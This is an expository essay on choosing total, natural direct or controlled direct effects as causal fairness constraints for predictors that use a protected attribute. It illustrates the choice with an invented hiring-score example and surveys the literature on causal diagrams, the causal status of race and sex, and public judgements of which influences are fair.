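# Choosing between total, direct and natural direct effects as fairness constraints on a predictor that uses a protected attribute

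## What it means to constrain an attribute's effect on a predictor

A predictor is a function that turns a person's recorded characteristics into a predicted outcome, such as the probability that a borrower will repay. The characteristics sometimes include a protected attribute, meaning a trait such as race or sex on which the law or common opinion restricts discrimination. A predictor fitted only for accuracy uses the attribute, and characteristics it has influenced such as schooling or work history, wherever doing so reduces error. A causal fairness constraint limits the attribute's average effect on the predictions. The developer picks a measure of that effect, requires it to be zero or within a stated bound, and looks for the most accurate predictor that complies.

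An attribute can affect a prediction by several routes, and people may object to some routes and accept others. The choice of measure matters a lot because the available measures include different routes.

### A hiring score

The following example is invented. An employer scores applicants by the predicted probability that a supervisor will rate them well. Sex is the protected attribute S, with S=1 for men and S=0 for women, and the pool is half men and half women. The only other thing on file is whether the applicant holds a certificate (M=1) or not (M=0). Among the men 80% hold one; among the women, 40%. The most accurate predictor, with no fairness requirement, gives these scores:

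| Applicant | Share of all applicants | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, no certificate | 30% | 0.2 |
| Woman, certificate | 20% | 0.5 |
| Man, no certificate | 10% | 0.3 |
| Man, certificate | 40% | 0.8 |

A man scores higher than a woman with the same certificate status, and men are twice as likely to hold the certificate. The certificate adds 0.3 to a woman's score and 0.5 to a man's, so the effect of sex among people with the same certificate status depends on whether they hold the certificate.

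### Mediators, background variables and potential outcomes

The certificate is a mediator because sex influences who holds one, and holding one influences the rating and the score. The attribute does not cause a background variable such as age, but the two can be correlated. Suppose the older applicants were mostly men and older people got better ratings. An analyst who ignored age would then mistake part of its influence for an influence of sex. The invented pool has no background variables, which keeps the arithmetic short.

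A causal diagram draws each variable as a point and each possible direct influence as an arrow. For the hiring score, the arrows run from sex to certificate, from certificate to score, and from sex to score. A path is a chain of arrows, so sex has two paths to the score, one direct and one through the certificate. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, point out that a diagram's assumptions lie in its missing arrows, because a missing arrow rules out a direct influence while an arrow only allows for one.

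Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, draw the predictor as a point, with an arrow coming in from each of its inputs and none going out. The diagram for a prediction is easier to defend than the diagram for a human decision because the developer wrote the function and knows exactly what goes into it. The arrow from sex to certificate, however, has to come from knowledge of the world.

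A potential outcome is the value a variable would take if someone set the attribute to a given value, possibly contrary to fact. M(1) is the certificate status an applicant would have as a man, and M(0) is the status the same applicant would have as a woman. Suppose a woman with a score of 0.2 has no certificate but would have earned one as a man. If the employer changes only the sex on her file, her score becomes 0.3. If the certificate changes too, as it would have in her case, her score becomes 0.8. Both 0.3 and 0.8 are reasonable answers to "what would she have scored as a man?", but 0.3 reflects only the direct path from sex to score, while 0.8 also includes the path through the certificate.

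Nobody can observe the certificate she would have had, so work of this kind mostly studies population averages. Even estimating those from data requires assumptions.

### The constrained problem

Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models*, give the task its general form. Write ψ(Z) for the prediction made from the inputs Z, Y for the real outcome, and Θ(ψ) for the chosen effect of S on the predictions. With squared error as the measure of inaccuracy, the problem is:

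minimise E[(Y − ψ(Z))²] over all functions ψ, subject to Θ(ψ) = 0.

A weaker version of the constraint replaces the equation with a bound, Θ(ψ) ≤ t. Without any constraint, the solution is the average outcome among people with the same inputs, so the 0.2 in the table is also the true share of women without a certificate who later earn a good rating.

A predictor that gives everyone the same score always meets a constraint of this kind, because S then has no effect on the score. That predictor is useless, so the error term is needed to select a more accurate one. Nabi and colleagues leave the choice of Θ to the user and work out solutions for several options, including the total effect and the natural direct effect.

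Θ is an average, so it can be zero even when the attribute raises some people's scores and lowers others' by the same total amount. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) describes a stricter standard, *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that the attribute not be a cause of the prediction for any individual.

### The outcome and the prediction

The attribute affects both the real outcome and the prediction, but the constraint applies only to its effect on the prediction. If supervisors in the example mark women down, they will continue to do so whatever score the employer computes. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* makes the same distinction, noting that even if the world is unfair because the attribute causes the outcome, the developer can still build a predictor that the attribute does not affect. In Nabi and colleagues' formulas, the real outcome Y appears in the error but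 not in the constraint, which compares values of ψ at S=1 and S=0.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) proves that the attribute has the same direct and indirect effects on the score with the smallest squared error as on the outcome that score predicts. An accurate predictor therefore reproduces the attribute's effects on the outcome, fair or unfair, unless someone deliberately changes it. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) stresses that after such a change, we can't infer the fairness of the outcome from the fairness of the predictions, or the reverse.

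A cut-off also makes an attribute's effect on the decision differ from its effect on the score, usually unintentionally, so constraining the score does not by itself constrain the decision. *Mind the Gap* works through a case in which rounding a probability to a yes or a no widens the gap between groups along both the direct and the indirect path. A cut-off also widens the gap in the hiring example. Men average 0.70 and women 0.32, a gap of 0.38, but if the employer shortlists everyone who scores above 0.5, 80% of the men and none of the women make the shortlist.

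A developer also has to decide how to treat the influences that people accept. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) describes two ways to treat an indirect effect. The developer can force it to zero in the predictions or require it to equal the indirect effect on the real outcome. Setting only the direct effect to zero, as in the problem above, does neither, so the indirect effect takes whatever value minimizes the error.

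### Three candidate effects

The total effect is the average change in the predictions when we switch S from 0 to 1 and let everything S influences change with it. The controlled direct effect is the average change when we switch S but hold the mediators at one stated value for everyone, for example by giving every applicant a certificate. The natural direct effect is the average change when we switch S but keep each person's mediators at the values they would have under the reference value, here S=0.

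In *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, Nabi and Benkeser (2024) propose constraining the total effect if every influence of the attribute is inappropriate. If some pathways are fair and influence outside them is not, they propose constraining a direct effect, which they formalise as the natural direct effect. If there are several mediators and people accept only some of them, the rule extends to a path-specific effect, the average change along a chosen set of paths.

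The employer's choice depends on whether it is fair that men score higher on average because more of them hold the certificate. An employer who thinks this is fair should constrain a direct effect, and one who thinks it is unfair should constrain the total effect. The mathematics does not help with that judgement, which Nabi and Benkeser leave to ethical standards and the particular setting. The same certificate might be acceptable in one trade and an arbitrary barrier in another.

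### Where the approach came from

In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first presented in 2001), Pearl compared the total, controlled and natural effects, using sex discrimination in hiring as one of his examples. He started from a 1996 US appeals court ruling, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, whose test was whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race or sex and "everything else had been the same". Pearl took "everything else" to mean the applicant's other attributes at the values they would have had under the original sex, and called the natural direct effect a literal translation of the test. With men as the reference group, it measures how men's hiring would change if employers treated their applications as though women had sent them. Pearl acknowledged that James Robins and Sander Greenland had used essentially the same criterion in epidemiology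 in 1992.

Pearl measured an effect on employers' decisions, and the step to building predictors came later. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) defined direct discrimination as the effect along the single arrow from attribute to decision, and indirect discrimination as the effect along paths through "redlining" attributes, such as an address, that can stand in for race. Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, agreed with linking discrimination to paths but objected to that paper's remedy because it repaired the existing data and left new cases unchanged, although new cases come from the same unfair population.

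Nabi and Shpitser proposed making predictions from a "fair world". This is the probability distribution closest to the observed one among those in which the effect along the disallowed paths lies within chosen bounds. Because real applicants come from the actual world, the method has to average over some of the information about them, a loss that Nabi and Shpitser accept as unavoidable.

They tried it on records from Broward County, Florida, predicting whether defendants would reoffend and treating prior convictions as an acceptable mediator of race's effect. Without a constraint, the direct effect of race multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. When they held that multiplier between 0.95 and 1.05, accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.4%. Nabi and Benkeser's 2024 version drops the fair world and constrains the prediction function itself.

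*Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) still defines a fair predictor in terms of allowed and disallowed paths. It sets one condition for each kind of path and proves that in some settings no predictor can meet both.

### Why group averages cannot do the job

Some fairness criteria compare groups without using a causal diagram. *Demographic parity* requires predictions to be statistically independent of the attribute, so that the average score is the same for men and women. *Equalized odds* requires that independence among people with the same actual outcome. Both are easy to compute, but neither distinguishes between the causal paths from the attribute to the prediction.

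Graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s are the standard illustration. Men's admission rate was 14 percentage points higher than women's. Plečko and Bareinboim describe two admissions processes that produce exactly this gap. In the first, the university ignores sex. Half of the women and 70% of the men apply to science departments, which admit 80% of applicants, while the arts and humanities admit 10%. In the second, the university ignores department and admits 24% of men and 10% of women. The gap comes entirely through department choice in the first process and entirely from the university's use of sex in the second.

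Comparing admission rates department by department would separate these two, but this approach does not work in general. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion computed from the joint distribution of attribute, features, outcome and prediction can always determine whether the attribute affects the prediction through an objectionable path. Their proof uses two different diagrams that can generate identical data. This requires influences to cancel exactly, which is less contrived than it sounds because, as they note, a developer who tunes a predictor to remove an effect is aiming for such a cancellation.

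Group rates can also misrepresent the total effect when a background variable is related to both the protected attribute and the outcome. Nabi and Shpitser construct a hypothetical case in which prior conviction is the protected attribute and sex is the background variable. Employers hire nearly equal shares of people with a conviction (5.95%) and without one (5.15%). But almost all the men have convictions, almost none of the women do, and employers prefer men. If convictions were assigned at random, the hiring rates would be 3.5% with a conviction and 12.5% without.

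In practice, opposing effects along different paths can also offset each other in the total effect. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) had language models and vision-language models, most of them small and none recent, score 60,884 synthetic résumés that match US population statistics. They estimated the effects of gender and race in 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and attribute. In 6 of the 120, a direct and an indirect effect ran in opposite directions and the estimated total effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so an auditor who checked only average scores would have passed all six.

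Yu and colleagues also found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations in which the résumé did not state the attribute or show a photograph. A model can only infer gender from such a résumé through something else on the page, most likely the first name, and the analysis included names among the mediators. If names had been recorded in enough detail, they should have accounted for that influence. But the estimation method merges rare categories into broader ones, and any influence the broader categories don't capture is counted as part of the "direct" effect. Whether an effect counts as direct therefore depends on which mediators the analysis includes and how finely they are recorded.

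## Defining the attribute and drawing the paths by which it acts

To separate direct from indirect influence, we first have to specify what changes when the attribute changes. "Had she been a man" could mean that the form said "male", that a recruiter took her for a man, or that she had lived as a man from birth. These give different answers about her certificate. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, argues that the usual trouble with race is an excess of possible interventions, each with its own effects, rather than a lack of them. Weinberger notes that someone who lost out on a job last week is presumably not asking whether she would have got it after a whole life as a person of another race, a life in which she might never have applied.

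### The same certificate under three definitions

In the invented hiring example, suppose the applicants earned their certificates at a training college years before they applied.

If S means the entry on the application form, changing it on the day of scoring does not affect who holds a certificate. The certificate is then a background variable, correlated with the entry but not caused by it. Switching the entry from female to male adds 0.1 to the score of an applicant without a certificate and 0.3 to the score of an applicant with one. Since 60% of the pool hold one, the average effect is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.22. There are no mediators, so the total and direct effects are equal.

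If S means sex as lived since birth, as it has so far in the example, the certificate comes later and is a mediator. The total effect is the gap between men's and women's average scores, 0.38. The natural direct effect keeps certificates at the women's rate of 40%, which gives 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18.

| What S means | Role of the certificate | Total effect | Natural direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
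| Entry on the form | Background variable | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Sex as lived since birth | Mediator | 0.38 | 0.18 |

If the attribute is perceived sex, the paths depend on who perceives it and when. The certificate already exists when a recruiter reads the application, so it is a background variable, as it is for the form. An admissions officer at the training college could have influenced who got a certificate, which makes the certificate a mediator, but that officer's perception has no direct arrow to the employer's score. No single perception therefore acts along both paths. Weinberger notes of a similar hiring diagram that the current employer's perception of a candidate's race has nothing to do with how she got her qualifications.

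A developer who defines S as the form entry can therefore report a total effect of zero while men still score higher through their certificates. Nabi and Benkeser's formulas can't detect this because they take the sorting as given. Nabi and Benkeser illustrate the total effect with a predictor that uses only the attribute and background variables, and add mediators as inputs for the direct effect.

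Schooling can also come before the attribute. In *Fairness in Decision-Making*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2017) imagine a company that hires purely on education, in a society where education makes people less religious. Hiring rates for believers and non-believers differ by the maximum possible amount, yet religion has no total or direct effect on hiring. If the attribute were instead the religion a person was raised in, schooling would come after it. Religious upbringing would then have a total effect on hiring under the same rule if it influenced schooling.

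The definition of a recorded attribute should also include who chose the category and what the options were. The current US federal standard has seven minimum categories for race and ethnicity, according to *Applying Race and Ethnicity in Health Disparities Research*. Other records rely on an official's judgement of appearance, and different societies may put similar people in different categories, according to *Incorporating polygenic risk scores and social determinants of health across populations*.

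### Drawing the diagram

The first step is to list every input to the predictor, the outcome, and any variable missing from the dataset that plausibly influences two or more of them, such as parents' income. *Defining the Need for Causal Inference*, a primer for transplant researchers, cites finding unmeasured variables as one benefit of drawing a diagram.

Each item then needs a date for when its value was settled, which may be long before it was recorded. Arrows can run only from earlier items to later ones. Some items have two dates and need to be split. For example, "neighbourhood" might mean where someone grew up or where they live now, and only the current address can reflect how landlords have treated them as an adult. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) warns that such social conditions are not necessarily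 effects of the attribute.

The developer can then use the chosen definition of the attribute to sort the variables that affect the outcome into mediators and background variables. Age is a background variable under all three definitions, but the classification of years of experience changes with the definition in the same way as the certificate's.

Plečko and Bareinboim's Standard Fairness Model is a template that groups the sorted variables into the attribute, the background variables, the mediators and the outcome. The developer doesn't have to decide which arrows to draw within a group or explain why the attribute and the background variables are correlated. The template is detailed enough for a total or natural direct effect, but a developer who wants to treat two mediators differently has to draw the arrows between them.

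Some arrows will remain in doubt. Analysts should record which ones, who disagrees about them, and what the effect would be under each version of the diagram. *Relative impact of genetic ancestry and neighborhood socioeconomic status on all-cause mortality* does something like this with two diagrams for deaths among African Americans, one based on biomedical theory and one on social science.

In the hiring example, the arrow from sex to certificate is doubtful. The employer may have found its male applicants through a trade school and its female applicants through a newspaper. Sex and certificates would then be correlated in this pool even though neither influenced the other, and the total effect would be 0.22 instead of 0.38. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the arrow belongs in the model, which is one reason Plečko and Bareinboim want domain experts, social scientists and policymakers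 to help build it.

How a variable is coded can matter as much as which arrows are drawn. Weinberger discusses a case from Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman (2020) in which an employer fires a man for being married to a man. If the data record the spouse's sex, changing only the employee's sex produces a woman married to a man, whom the employer would have kept. If the data instead record whether the marriage is same-sex, the same change produces a woman married to a woman, whom the employer would also have fired. Both codings hold the same facts, but a direct effect of the employee's sex appears only with the first.

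### Whether race and sex are separable causes

An older objection is that race and sex have no causal paths to draw. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland wrote that there is "no causation without manipulation", and he held that race and sex are not causes because no experimenter can assign them. Practical impossibility alone is a weak reason, since experimenters may not force people to smoke either, yet smoking can still be a cause. Weinberger gives a better reason, based on how experiments distinguish a cause from a mere correlate. They vary one property while the others stay similar across the groups. If varying a property meant varying everything else about a person, it would no longer make sense to ask whether that property caused the outcome or was only correlated with it.

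Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raise an objection that would hold even if the manipulation were possible. It concerns *modularity*, the assumption in causal diagrams that each arrow represents a separate mechanism, so altering one leaves the others unchanged. The split between direct and indirect effects depends on this assumption.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion as an analogy. If a causal diagram has arrows from "Catholic" to Sunday Mass and to belief in papal infallibility, modularity implies that all Catholics could swap Mass for Saturday services at a temple while "Catholic" kept its meaning and all its other effects. They find this absurd because the practices are part of what Catholicism is, much as hydrogen is part of water and not an effect of it.

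They think sex is like this too. In the Berkeley admissions case, part of what sex means socially is that more men than women apply to mathematics and that people think of mathematics as male. Calculating how women would fare if both sexes applied at equal rates describes a world where sex means something else, so it may not show whether the present process discriminates.

They also argue on moral grounds that an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is being irrational, perhaps cruel, but is not discriminating in the weighty sense, because earlobes make no difference elsewhere in society. In their view, the "direct effect" of sex is objectionable only because of the social patterns that the diagram treats as indirect effects.

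The objection applies only partly to a predictor. The developer can type "male" into any file and run the function again, so the controlled direct effect is computable whatever kind of thing sex turns out to be. The objection can still apply to how the result is interpreted, since calling it "the effect of sex" suggests more than a changed entry. Computing the natural direct effect also requires the certificates that men would have held as women, and computing the total effect requires both those and the certificates that women would have held as men.

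Lily Hu's essay *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019) shows how hard it is to determine counterfactual values. Jamal, who is Black, has a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. His white counterpart, Greg, might have 3.7 at the same school, 3.9 there after an adjustment for that school's racial gap in grades, or 3.82 at a nearby, mostly white school after an adjustment for the national gap. Hu sees no causal fact that settles which Greg is the right counterpart. She argues that people choose the one whose treatment matches what they already think is fair, so the causal diagram depends on their moral judgement.

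A clear definition of the attribute rules out some comparisons. If race means race as lived since birth, it may have influenced which school Jamal attended, so comparing him with a counterpart at the same school could leave out part of the effect. The definition doesn't determine whether to use a national or a statewide gap. A developer has some reason to prefer the gap in the population the predictor will score, though that is also a choice.

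### What the replies rescue

Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 to study the effect of the decision maker's perception of race instead of race itself. Weinberger prefers to say that experimenters manipulate a signal to learn about the effect of race itself. In their 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. They chose the names using birth records and a survey, and left out Maurice and Jerome because respondents did not perceive those names as Black.

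Changing the signals of an attribute to measure its effect works well when one signal carries the information, but badly when it is unclear which signals to include. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics restaged it with a male actor as Hillary Clinton and a female actor as Donald Trump, each copying the original words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male "Clinton" less than the real one and wondered why he smiled so much. A fair test might have needed different gestures for a man, and then perhaps different jokes and clothes. Weinberger accepts that in such an extreme case, a claim about the effect of gender has no clear causal interpretation. A score built from two columns is an easy case, while one built from video interviews would be much closer to the debate.

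Changing a signal of the attribute, such as the name on a résumé, can at best define the direct effect. It helps little with the total effect, because a new name doesn't reproduce the years in which one applicant got a certificate and another didn't. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that it can define even the direct effect. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), they conclude that a racial cue brings other traits to mind along with the category.

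A protected attribute can be split into components. Sen and Wasow (2016) described race as a "bundle of sticks", some of which a researcher can change. Weinberger objects that this image doesn't explain what ties the sticks together, or why an experimenter varies a name in one particular way. Suk and Lyu (2026) make the idea more precise in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*. They discuss a basketball question from a 1980s SAT mathematics exam, which about 27% more male than female test-takers answered correctly. They ask how a girl would have done with a boy's typical exposure to sport, rather than how she would have done as a boy.

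The separable effects approach replaces the attribute with components that act along different paths. The separable direct effect is E[Y(1, a) − Y(0, a)], where the component on the direct path changes from 0 to 1 and the component that acts through the mediator stays at a. In the hiring example, the components could be the sex on the form and access to training. With access at the women's level, changing the sex on the form adds 0.18. Then giving everyone the men's level of access adds 0.20, for a total of 0.38.

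This restores both effects, but only for the components someone has named. If access to training explains half of the certificate gap, the total effect omits the other half. The components also always vary together in real data, since no applicant is male on the form but has a woman's access to training. The estimate therefore assumes that each component acts only along its own path, which is close to the modularity that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny.

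One option is to accept causes that nobody can manipulate, a position Clark and Madelyn Glymour defended in their 2014 commentary *Race and Sex Are Causes*. Pearl likewise treats an intervention as a change to an equation in the model, so the moon can cause tides although nobody can move it. Nabi and Benkeser also define Y(s) as whatever the equation for Y returns when S equals s, whether or not anyone could bring this about. Total and direct effects are then both formally well defined. This answers Holland's objection, but it assumes modular equations and so doesn't answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's.

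Woodward (2026), a leading interventionist, argues in *Race as a Cause* that claims such as "race causes low income" involve unclear counterfactuals, ambiguous interventions and failures of modularity. Woodward would keep causal analysis but replace these claims with ones about specific racialised mechanisms, which is close to the component approach. *Causal agnosticism about race* recommends withholding judgement on whether race causes any given outcome, partly because it is ambiguous what race is and partly because some combinations of race and circumstances almost never occur in data.

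Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, disputes the premise, shared by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann and many of their opponents, that an effect of race must hold all else equal. Leavitt ties membership in a racial category to actual or presumed descent, so a white person with a profile more typical of Black people is unusual but still white. A researcher can then compare a decision maker's responses to files that differ in race but have identical traits, or to files whose traits follow each racial group's own distribution. Leavitt calls the first the all-else-equal effect and the second the within-race effect, allows for mixtures of the two, and counts all of them as causal. In a reanalysis of a campaign experiment, Hispanic voters showed a clear preference for a Hispanic candidate under the within-race effect but none under the all-else-equal effect.

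Leavitt's definitions apply to the hiring score if the employer's function is treated as the decision maker and the certificate rates come from the pool. The all-else-equal effect is 0.22, and the within-group effect is 0.38. Neither requires imagining a woman's life as a man. But the 0.38 is just the difference between two group averages. It matches the total effect here only because the invented pool has no background variables under the lived-since-birth definition. A developer who wants to constrain the total effect, rather than only equalise average scores, still has to claim that living as a man or a woman changed who earned the certificate.

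## Finding out which influences a community accepts

A finished diagram can show that sex influences who holds the certificate and that the certificate influences the score, but neither the diagram nor more data can show whether this is fair. Kilbertus and colleagues say that their fairness labels are choices. For example, a "proxy" is a variable that is downstream of the attribute and that people have decided to treat as suspect.

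Whether a path is acceptable can also depend on the job, even when the causal diagram and the data are the same. Nabi and Shpitser give the example of a firm that hires based on the results of a physical fitness test. If gender influences the results, it influences hiring through the test. They think this can be appropriate for construction work but not for accounting.

Nabi and Shpitser then add a second mediator to the construction firm example, the applicant's number of children. They accept gender's influence through a strength test but reject its influence through children, arguing that women's careers should not suffer because women bear children. They call this view the consensus but cite no survey.

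### Whose judgement counts

Nabi and Shpitser treat human intuition as the gold standard for a fairness method, which leaves open whose intuition to consult. The candidates are the people the predictor scores, the relevant profession, the organisation deploying the predictor and the legislature.

The people a predictor scores bear the consequences, and they may know things about a causal path that nobody else does, such as why so few women took the certificate course. They also have a stake in which paths are accepted. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a study in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when it predicted in their favour, even if it was described as biased against a demographic group. An employer who consults applicants therefore needs to hear from both men and women.

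Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, suggest asking experts in the field where the predictor will be used to sort mediators into justifiable and unjustifiable ones. If one mediator is a professional certificate, for example, these experts are well placed to say whether people who hold it do better work, but they have no special authority on whether women should score lower because fewer of them hold it.

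The deploying organisation has to choose which influences to accept when it builds or buys the predictor, but it also benefits from accuracy. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), participants discussed Kiva, a non-profit whose website lets people lend small sums to borrowers. They questioned how far Kiva should decide which information affects the order of loans on the site. One compared this to "playing God" and wanted to give lenders filters so they could judge for themselves. Filters would move the decision from Kiva to the lenders rather than to the borrowers.

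A legislature is accountable to voters and can pass rules that bind everyone, but it can't review every mediator in every predictor. Those rules limit which influences the other three may accept.

It seems sensible for the profession to judge whether a mediator matters for the task, and for the people on both sides of the gap to judge whether the attribute should be allowed to act through it. The deploying organisation runs the process and is responsible for the result. Consultation of this kind is rare, at least in health research. *Reporting of equity in observational epidemiology*, a review of studies relevant to equity, found that only 10 (3%) involved patients, community members or other interested groups in framing the questions and design.

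### Words for accepted and rejected influences

Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable *resolving* if the attribute influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. In the Berkeley admissions case, department choice could be a resolving variable. A *proxy* is a variable, such as a name or the language spoken at home, that is closely correlated with the attribute and that people think should not affect the prediction.

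The two labels come with opposite defaults. From what Kilbertus and colleagues call the sceptical viewpoint, every path from the attribute to the prediction is a problem unless it passes through a resolving variable, while from the benevolent viewpoint every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. The default applies to any mediator that nobody has discussed. If the employer never discusses the certificate, a sceptic blocks the path through it, which points towards constraining the total effect, while someone who takes the benevolent viewpoint leaves that path open.

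Other authors contrast *explaining* variables with proxy or *redlining* variables. *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* (2024) explains that redlining was the US practice of denying people financial services because of their postal code. Binkyte and colleagues imagine an employer whose hiring may depend on candidates' political beliefs. Those beliefs can influence where candidates live and how much community service they do. In their view, the employer can justify a gap in hiring between liberals and conservatives by pointing to community service, which indicates suitability for the job, but not by pointing to home addresses.

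They also hold that the direct path is always discriminatory. Nabi and Shpitser are more flexible. In their account of affirmative action, a university deliberately strengthens the effect of race on admission along chosen paths, which may include the direct path.

Health researchers have tried to define which influences on care are fair, but their definitions differ. *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (Jackson, 2019) calls a covariate *allowable* if differences that arise from it are fair, so that researchers may adjust for it before measuring a disparity. A well-known definition, from the Institute of Medicine's 2003 report *Unequal Treatment*, counts a racial or ethnic difference in the quality of care as a disparity unless it is due to clinical need, patients' preferences, the appropriateness of the treatment or access-related factors. Jackson's summary of this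 definition includes needs and preferences but omits access, and in Jackson's example treatment should not depend on socioeconomic status, which includes private insurance. A gap that arises because fewer Black patients have insurance could therefore count as a disparity under Jackson's version but not under the Institute's.

To decide whether a covariate is allowable, Jackson asks whether anyone can change it or respond to it, what criteria society has agreed on for distributing the good in question, and what the measurement is for. Jackson's example is high blood pressure among Black and white patients in the US. Black patients arrive with more chronic conditions, partly because they have faced barriers to care. A clinic can't undo that history, but it can treat diabetes or call in a specialist, so Jackson thinks it reasonable to make existing conditions non-allowable when measuring disparities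 in prognosis. If an outside body is ranking clinics, however, the same choice would penalise those that serve sicker patients and might encourage them to turn such patients away, so existing conditions may have to be allowable.

An allowable covariate doesn't have to be a mediator. Age, for example, is usually allowable in this research even though race doesn't cause age. Jackson also avoids defining a disparity by its causes. A developer can use Jackson's tests but needs to apply them to the variables that the attribute influences.

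### A rule that one profession has settled

Researchers in educational testing accept that groups may differ in their average results on a test question because they differ in the ability the test measures. The question is biased if group membership affects the answers of people with the same ability. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, draws this rule as a causal diagram. The path from group to ability to answer is permissible, with ability as a resolving variable, and the direct path from group to answer is unfair.

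Under this rule, the SAT basketball question in the previous section is fair if boys do better on it only because they are better at the mathematics it tests. If a girl with the same mathematical ability as a boy is more likely to get it wrong because she has seen less basketball, the question is biased, and the test-maker should fix or remove it.

The profession could agree on this because a test has a stated purpose. A mathematics test is supposed to respond only to mathematical ability. Suk warns that the permissible paths still need a justification based on what the test measures and how people will use it. The rule also covers only the test question, not whether the difference in ability came from worse schools or whether a university should admit students on their scores. A hiring score has no such clean target, because supervisors' ratings reflect their prejudices as well as the quality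 of the work.

### What people say when asked

The best-known survey of fairness judgements about inputs is by Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. They asked 576 people in the US about COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. For each of ten inputs, respondents rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that it was fair to use that information in deciding on bail. These are the answers of the 196 respondents recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, leaving out neutral ones:

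| Input | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of employment and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Neighbourhood safety | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

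The other 380 respondents, a sample chosen to match the US census, ranked the inputs in a similar order but agreed with each other less.

In a pilot survey, the researchers offered eight possible reasons for a verdict. Respondents cited relevance in 74% of their answers, and more than 40% mentioned whether the input causes the outcome or whether anyone can assess it reliably. They cited reasons related to discrimination less often.

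Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then trained a single model to predict each person's verdict from that person's own ratings of the eight properties. It was right 88% of the time for the Mechanical Turk sample and 87% for the other. They concluded that people reason about fairness in much the same way and disagree mostly about facts, particularly causal ones. Respondents' agreement on whether membership of a protected group can cause a given input was below 0.2, where 1 is complete agreement. The researchers hoped better causal data might therefore bring fairness judgements closer together.

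That may be too optimistic. Relevance was by far the strongest predictor of a verdict, and each extra point multiplied the odds of a "fair" answer by 2.47. But "relevant for making this decision" means nearly the same as "fair to use", so factual and moral judgments are less clearly separated than the result suggests.

A bigger problem with using the survey to choose a constraint is that respondents judged the input and gave little weight to the attribute's influence on it. Those who thought that group membership could cause an input were no more or less likely to call it fair (odds ratio 1.03). The survey was set in Broward County, where Nabi and Shpitser accepted the path through prior convictions, and 94% of the table's respondents accepted a defendant's own criminal history as an input. That figure does not show that respondents accepted that path, because nobody asked them whether race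 may raise a prediction through convictions.

People's answers also depend on what they know about the consequences. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the empirical research, describes a study in which most respondents disliked the use of race and gender to assess defendants before trial. Support rose substantially once they heard that including these inputs could lead to better outcomes for minorities. A 2019 experiment described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* found that, of several mathematical definitions of fairness, demographic parity came closest to people's own judgements about predicting crime and skin cancer. Demographic parity requires equal average predictions across groups, which can mean overriding inputs that people accept when they consider them one at a time.

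*Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) sets out three questions: whether an input is fair to use when its effect on the results is unknown, whether it is fair if it makes the predictions more accurate, and whether it is fair even if it widens a disparity. The third question is the closest to a question about a causal path, although it doesn't mention that the attribute influences the input.

More recent studies let participants set fairness criteria themselves. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants chose and ranked the features they wanted to protect, matched each with a fairness measure and set a threshold for it. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), 18 people devised their own criteria for a credit-rating model, and some of these ruled out a feature or limited its importance. Neither study collected views on causal paths, and no published survey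 from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so.

The closest evidence comes from two experiments with 1,193 people, reported in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025). Participants read about an algorithm that helped with hiring or bail decisions. Depending on the version, it treated similar people equally, favoured members of historically marginalised groups over similar people, or favoured members of privileged groups. Favouring one of two similar people because of their group amounts to a direct effect, although the researchers didn't use that term.

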